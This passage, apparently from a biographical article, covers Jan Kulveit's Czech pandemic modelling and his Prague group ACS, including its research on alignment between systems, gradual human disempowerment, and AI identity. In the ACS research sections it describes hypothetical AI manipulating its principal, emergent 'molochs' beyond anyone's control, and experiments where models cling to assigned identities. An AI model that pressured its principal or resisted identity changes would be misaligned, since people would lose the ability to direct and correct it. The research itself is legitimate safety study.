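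The health ministry answered that nobody could apply the system "robotically". Experts also had to consider illness, deaths and the load on hospitals, and the government had to approve each change. Kulveit agreed that PES was never meant to be a perfect autopilot, though in 2022 he listed it under the heading "NPI [non-pharmaceutical intervention] autopilot". The episode showed that such a system can restrain a government only as long as the government keeps to the rules.

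From March to June 2021, a scientific advisory group that Kulveit had helped create guided the government's response. He also wrote for the public. By his own account, most Czech journalists who covered the pandemic followed his Facebook page, and about half a million people read his most popular newspaper article. The CNN Prima News report on PES consists largely of quotations from his posts.

The effect of the advice is hard to judge. When a reader pointed out that Czechia did well in the first wave and very badly later, Kulveit replied that he had little influence on the response to the first wave. He said the country then changed its health minister four times, and ministers differed greatly in how much outside advice they wanted. He also thought comparisons of reported deaths made Czechia look worse than it was, because other countries in the region had counted deaths less completely.

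### What Kulveit and Leech concluded

Kulveit considered the *Science* study a success and wrote that civil servants in several governments had used it. But it lacked the part he thought governments needed most, a comparison of each measure's burden with its benefit. In *How we failed* (2022), he and Gavin Leech explained that an early version had made this comparison using a survey of how much people minded each restriction, for example two weeks without bars compared with two months of compulsory masks. The reviewers objected to the approach, and the team removed it.

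Reviewers also disliked the use of forecasters' estimates. One reader asked how the team knew that either method was accurate. The team replied that the forecasters had excellent records and that antibody studies had later supported some of their estimates. Its defence of the survey was weaker. The team had designed and completed the cost analysis in under three weeks and admitted that the analysis had flaws.

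The two men thought the biggest missed opportunity was a forecast of the second wave. In June 2020 the team had estimates of how restrictions and the seasons affected transmission, and forecasters who could predict when governments would act. They wrote that with $100,000 to $500,000, the team could have warned Western countries about three months ahead. Nobody can check this, since the team never built the forecast, and its accuracy would have depended on predicting political decisions months in advance.

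A large funder from outside effective altruism offered money, but Oxford could not accept it in a form that let the team hire forecasters in time, and the funder could not give it to a charity it had not vetted. No EA funder provided the money instead. The trouble with Oxford is plausible given Sandberg's report, which describes a joke unit of work that an FHI administrator invented. One "Oxford" equalled reading and writing 308 emails, the number needed to get one small approved grant into the institute's account.

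Kulveit and Leech also criticised their own community. American rationalists and effective altruists had recognised the value of masks early but failed to change US policy, even though some had contacts close to the public health authorities. Many stayed too cautious after vaccination, and some dismissed official sources even when these were right.

In the comments, Kulveit suggested a way around slow peer review. The Czech advisory group had been able to judge an analysis on its quality without waiting months for a journal, and he thought similar bodies elsewhere, or an institution such as the WHO or the ECDC, could do the same. A follow-up post in April 2022 argued for emergency response teams.

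## The Alignment of Complex Systems group

In 2022 Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak, a co-author of the *Science* study, announced the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS) at Charles University in Prague. The two formed its core. Gavin Leech, another colleague from the pandemic work, helped write the announcement. He and Mihaly Barasz were among the first collaborators.

ACS resembles the institute that CZEA had hoped to explore in its plans for 2018, and it has the same academic partner. On the university side, it belongs to the Center for Theoretical Study, a small institute whose researchers work on subjects as different as statistical physics, evolutionary biology and cultural anthropology. A nonprofit also supports the group, which gives it more flexibility and lets it pay competitive salaries.

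The founders wanted easy access to academic knowledge, which they thought people on LessWrong sometimes undervalued. They considered parts of academic culture dysfunctional but other parts very good, and expected critics at the university to help them keep to the good norms. Researchers who wanted an academic career would also give up less by joining ACS than by working independently, and students could write master's and doctoral theses there.

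CZEA had lost people because of low pay, and ACS offered higher salaries. *ACS is hiring* (Kulveit, 2025) advertised posts in Prague, London or the San Francisco Bay Area at $80,000 to $300,000, on contracts of one to two years. The bottom of that range is more than five times the $15,000 that Kulveit gave in 2018 as a mathematician's salary in Prague.

Much of ACS's funding has come from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on the advice of evaluators convened by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022). They recommended $425,000 for ACS in its founding year, payable through Epistea, a Czech charity. The recommended amount fell to $64,000 in the *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and rose to $706,000 in the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The 2025 amount includes a $306,000 matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only if other donors also give.

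These grants are weak evidence of wide agreement about the group's value. The fund designed its process to favour projects that excite at least one evaluator. In 2025 a panel of three evaluators accounted for $689,000 of the recommendation, and the main panel of six for $17,000.

### A problem at every boundary

ACS started from the idea of an "alignment interface", its term for the boundary between two systems with different goals. Each such boundary has its own alignment problem, including the one between an AI system and its developers and the one between an AI company and the government that regulates it.

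Researchers usually study one boundary and set the others aside, which is reasonable if the problems hardly affect each other. A typical plan is to align the first very powerful AI with its creators and assume that it will then handle everything else well, including politics. ACS thought it quite likely that the problems interact strongly, so a solution at one boundary can change the problem at the next.

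One of the group's examples is a narrow AI system that is good at modelling and persuading people. Suppose a political party owns it (the party is an invented detail). Even if the system does exactly what the party asks, the party can now use persuasion to win votes that it once had to earn with policies, so its goals can drift further from those of the voters.

The announcement listed some closely related approaches, including Andrew Critch and David Krueger's work on many AI systems that serve many people. It then described three lines of research.

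### Wholes and their parts

The first is hierarchical agency, the relation between an agent and the agents it is made of. A company and its employees all have goals, as do a country and its politicians, or a movement and its followers. Game theory describes how agents at the same level interact, and provides precise concepts of cooperation, threats and defection. ACS wanted a "vertical game theory" that would do the same for a whole and its parts.

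An ordinary game in game theory has a fixed list of players, and what each player wants is also fixed. A cult does not fit this description, because it changes what its followers want. In the group's terms, the followers become less like agents and the cult becomes more like one. A team inside a company can also come into conflict with the company as a whole, partly over the loyalty of the people who belong to both.

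Existing theories cover parts of this. Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective one, but it takes the individuals as given and leaves out the collective's influence on them. Models of markets and traders include influence in both directions but allow only a narrow range of interactions. One commenter pointed out that organisational economics already has extensive game theory about firms and their employees, managers and contractors, though that field also has many unsolved problems. ACS acknowledged partial answers in economics, sociology and evolutionary biology, but claims that nobody has a general theory.

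The group called this one of the critical bottlenecks for alignment, mainly because companies and states often have more power than any individual. If AI develops gradually, they will probably keep that power while machines take over more and more of the work people do inside them. A method for aligning AI with "humanity" then also has to deal with these larger agents.

### Which part of a person should an AI obey?

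The second line of research concerns the principal, the person or group with whom an AI is supposed to be aligned. Kulveit's 2018 essay had already questioned whether people have consistent preferences, and ACS now described the problem with a simple model. In this model, a person consists of several parts that share the same beliefs about the world but have different preferences, and a mechanism such as a vote combines those preferences into a decision.

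As an illustration, suppose that three parts of one person have to choose between option A and option B, and value them as follows:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First part | 3 | 2 |
| Second part | 3 | 2 |
| Third part | 0 | 5 |
| Sum of values | 6 | 9 |
| Votes | 2 | 1 |

A wins a majority vote, while B has the higher total value. An AI told to do what the person wants could defend either choice.

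More information about the person might not help. Adding up the three parts' values makes sense only if they use the same scale, and nobody knows how to compare them. If the AI multiplies the third part's values by some weight w, option B scores 4 + 5w against 6 for option A, so B wins only if w is above 0.4. The vote avoids this problem, but only by ignoring that the third part cares far more than the other two.

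ACS considered it potentially dangerous for an AI to appear to solve this problem by pressuring the person to change. Under some definitions of alignment, an AI can serve its principal more easily if the principal has no inner conflicts, so it has an incentive to remove them. In the example, the AI could put pressure on the third part until that part also valued A at 3 and B at 2. The vote and the sum would then both pick A, and the AI would satisfy both definitions.

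A commenter working on shard theory, an account of how values form during learning, argued that AI systems will have inner conflicts too. The commenter imagined a three-layer network rewarded for manipulating people, solving maths problems and helping people. If each layer specialised completely in one task, and training for that task adjusted only that layer, the layers would end up with different values and the network's behaviour would be a compromise among them. The commenter admitted that real specialisation is much weaker. Kulveit replied that these "shards" were basically the same as the parts of the mind in his own essay.

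### Many AI systems at once

The third line of research drew on Eric Drexler's *Comprehensive AI Services*, which describes advanced AI as a collection of services. ACS imagined an ecosystem of AI systems that differ in power, specialisation and agency, none of them strong enough to take over the rest.

Checking each system separately may not be enough in such a world. One question is which kinds of system would be favoured by competition, whatever their designers intended. Another is whether patterns of behaviour could emerge across many systems and act as if they had goals of their own. The group called such patterns "molochs". No developer would have built one, so there would be no single system to inspect or switch off.

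### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, rejected the whole approach in the comments. He wrote that the boundary between developers and a single AI is "hugely more difficult, hugely more lethal, and vastly qualitatively different" from every other. He agreed that other boundaries have serious problems, such as a disloyal employee selling an AI lab's code. But he argued that the skills needed to prevent that have nothing in common with those needed to build a very powerful AI that does not kill everyone. In his view, nobody had a plan for the technical problem, so people turned to something that looked easier and drew a neat diagram connecting the two.

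Kulveit answered that their disagreement was deeper. He thought Yudkowsky pictured a sharp line between weak systems, which are safe but useless for alignment research, and strong ones, which could help but will kill people by default. Kulveit expected mostly continuous change. He thought that sudden jumps can happen but people can often see them coming, and that with good enough tools for understanding and overseeing AI, people could slow down in time.

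Kulveit also concluded that politics and daily life would become very strange well before AI became powerful enough to take over, which made plans based on today's politics unreliable. He thought no single system would get a decisive lead, because the strongest AI would still be much weaker than the rest of the world, which would fight back. The task would then be to keep a whole ecosystem safe, which includes preventing anyone from building a superintelligent agent without limits. He admitted that he would be much more pessimistic, including about his own work, if he shared Yudkowsky's view of sudden change.

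Other commenters doubted that continuity was the real point of disagreement. One, who had reacted much as Yudkowsky had, did not think continuity would settle the matter and guessed that Yudkowsky did not either. Another objected that Kulveit had bundled together assumptions that could each be true without the others: that models which behave very differently are far apart in the space of possible models, that AI will advance slowly, and that some models will be weak enough to be safe but strong enough to help with alignment.

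In reply to the first, Kulveit said he had deliberately skipped several steps, and he gave some of them as questions. If AI systems do much of the alignment work inside companies such as OpenAI, and all of society is arguing about it, won't the rest of the world try to influence that work? Does it make no difference to the technical problem whether 300 or 30,000 people work on it?

The questions connect politics with the technical work through money and attention, but they do not show that the two need similar skills, which Yudkowsky had denied. Slow progress would give more people time to act, but the technical problem could still decide the outcome.

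Another commenter defended the diagram by arguing that nobody really knows what the goal of alignment is. People's preferences might change step by step, with their approval at each step, until they wanted something we would now find repugnant. We couldn't tell whether that would be success or failure by looking at a single boundary.

### *Gradual Disempowerment*

*Gradual Disempowerment*, announced by Kulveit in January 2025 and published as a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML that year, applies this way of thinking to society as a whole. Economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI does these jobs better and more cheaply, that dependence weakens. A government funded by taxes on automated companies has less reason to care what its citizens want, and a strike no longer threatens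 anyone. Companies and countries that keep people in important roles fall behind those that replace them. Losing influence in one area also leads to losses in others, since wealth buys political power and both shape culture. People could therefore lose control permanently even if no AI system tries to seize it.

A serious objection is that people would have AI too. If every system faithfully served its user, ordinary people could ask how to protect their interests, and their AI would warn them long before it was too late. The paper answers that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, because the pressure comes from competition. To take an invented example, a shopkeeper's AI might correctly advise her to replace her staff because her rivals are replacing theirs. If every shopkeeper takes such advice, employees everywhere lose bargaining power, although each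 AI has served its owner well. This explains how good advice can lead to a bad result, but it does not show that people with such capable advisers would fail to agree on rules to prevent it.

### What an AI takes itself to be

The group also studies AI models directly. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Filan (2024) interviewed Kulveit about a December 2023 paper that compares language models with agents in active inference, a theory in which agents act to make their predictions come true. The comparison works only in part, because a language model predicts text but lacks a tight feedback loop between its actions and what it then perceives.

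*The Artificial Self* (2026), which appears among Kulveit's posts on LessWrong, argues that a model's picture of itself affects its behaviour, and that human ideas such as "self" and "intent" need careful translation before they are applied to AI. A person has one body and one continuous life, whereas a company can copy a model, run it in a simulation or return it to an earlier state. The model's "self" could therefore be a single conversation, or it could be the weights (the learned numbers that all its conversations share). Only the first kind of self would end when a conversation ends.

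According to a summary by jeybird248 in *Literature Review*, the experiments found that changing this boundary could alter a model's tendency towards harmful actions as much as changing its explicit goals. If that holds up, a safety test that varies only a model's goals misses a factor that can matter as much.

Another of the paper's experiments tested how stable such identities are by asking a range of models to rate a switch from one identity to another. A follow-up, *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable*, gave models self-contradictory identities through the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. Models sometimes preferred to keep these identities rather than switch to coherent ones. Older models may have missed the contradictions, but a weaker form of the pattern also appeared in the more capable GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. A model's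 preference for keeping an identity is therefore poor evidence that the identity makes sense.

Work on hierarchical agency has moved more slowly, and the vertical game theory proposed in 2022 remains a goal. In November 2024, more than two years after the announcement, Kulveit published the essay *Hierarchical Agency: A Missing Piece in AI Alignment*. In October 2026, his LessWrong profile still listed "actually good mathematized theories of cooperation and coordination" among his research interests and recommended three texts on the subject, one of them by another researcher, Richard Ngo. Of the 20 posts that the profile dates between June 2025 and May 2026, six concern the identity or self-knowledge of AI models, and none has hierarchical agency in its title.

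### Mentoring and present work

Kulveit is a mentor at the training programme MATS. According to his page there, he researches systems of people and AI, and "cooperation and kindness across scales".

ACS also has ties to PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), a fellowship programme that brings researchers from other sciences into AI alignment. In 2022 PIBBSS ran for 12 weeks with 20 fellows and 14 mentors. About five fellows came from philosophy and about four from physics and the study of complex systems, the route Kulveit had taken. The clearest link between the two organisations is Nora Ammann, who commented on a draft of the ACS announcement. Foresight Institute's *Nora Ammann* describes her as co-founder and head of PIBBSS and a research affiliate of ACS.

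ACS's research subjects had shifted noticeably between 2022 and October 2025, when it advertised several posts. One researcher would study gradual disempowerment and might work on anything from economic models to history. A second would study the psychology and social behaviour of language models, including how ideologies spread between them, and a third would turn such ideas into machine learning experiments. Kulveit warned applicants that the work involved a lot of travel, could be psychologically hard and did not always give clear feedback on whether an idea was right.

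He also wrote that the group forecast better than typical "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records, and had understood the importance of methods such as chain-of-thought reasoning before this was public knowledge. Outsiders can check little of this, because ACS spends little time on public forecasts and generally does not publish ideas that would mostly make AI more capable.

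In December 2025 Charles University's *Natural and artificial intelligence* named Kulveit as the coordinator of this research and listed five other contributors: Gavenčiak, Ammann, Ada Böhm, Clem von Stengel and Marek Hudík. In October 2026 he still described himself as a researcher at ACS. His LessWrong posts from that year include an invitation to a workshop on what a stable civilisation might look like after the arrival of human-level AI, and *An Alignment Journal*, which announced a planned peer-reviewed journal for AI alignment.
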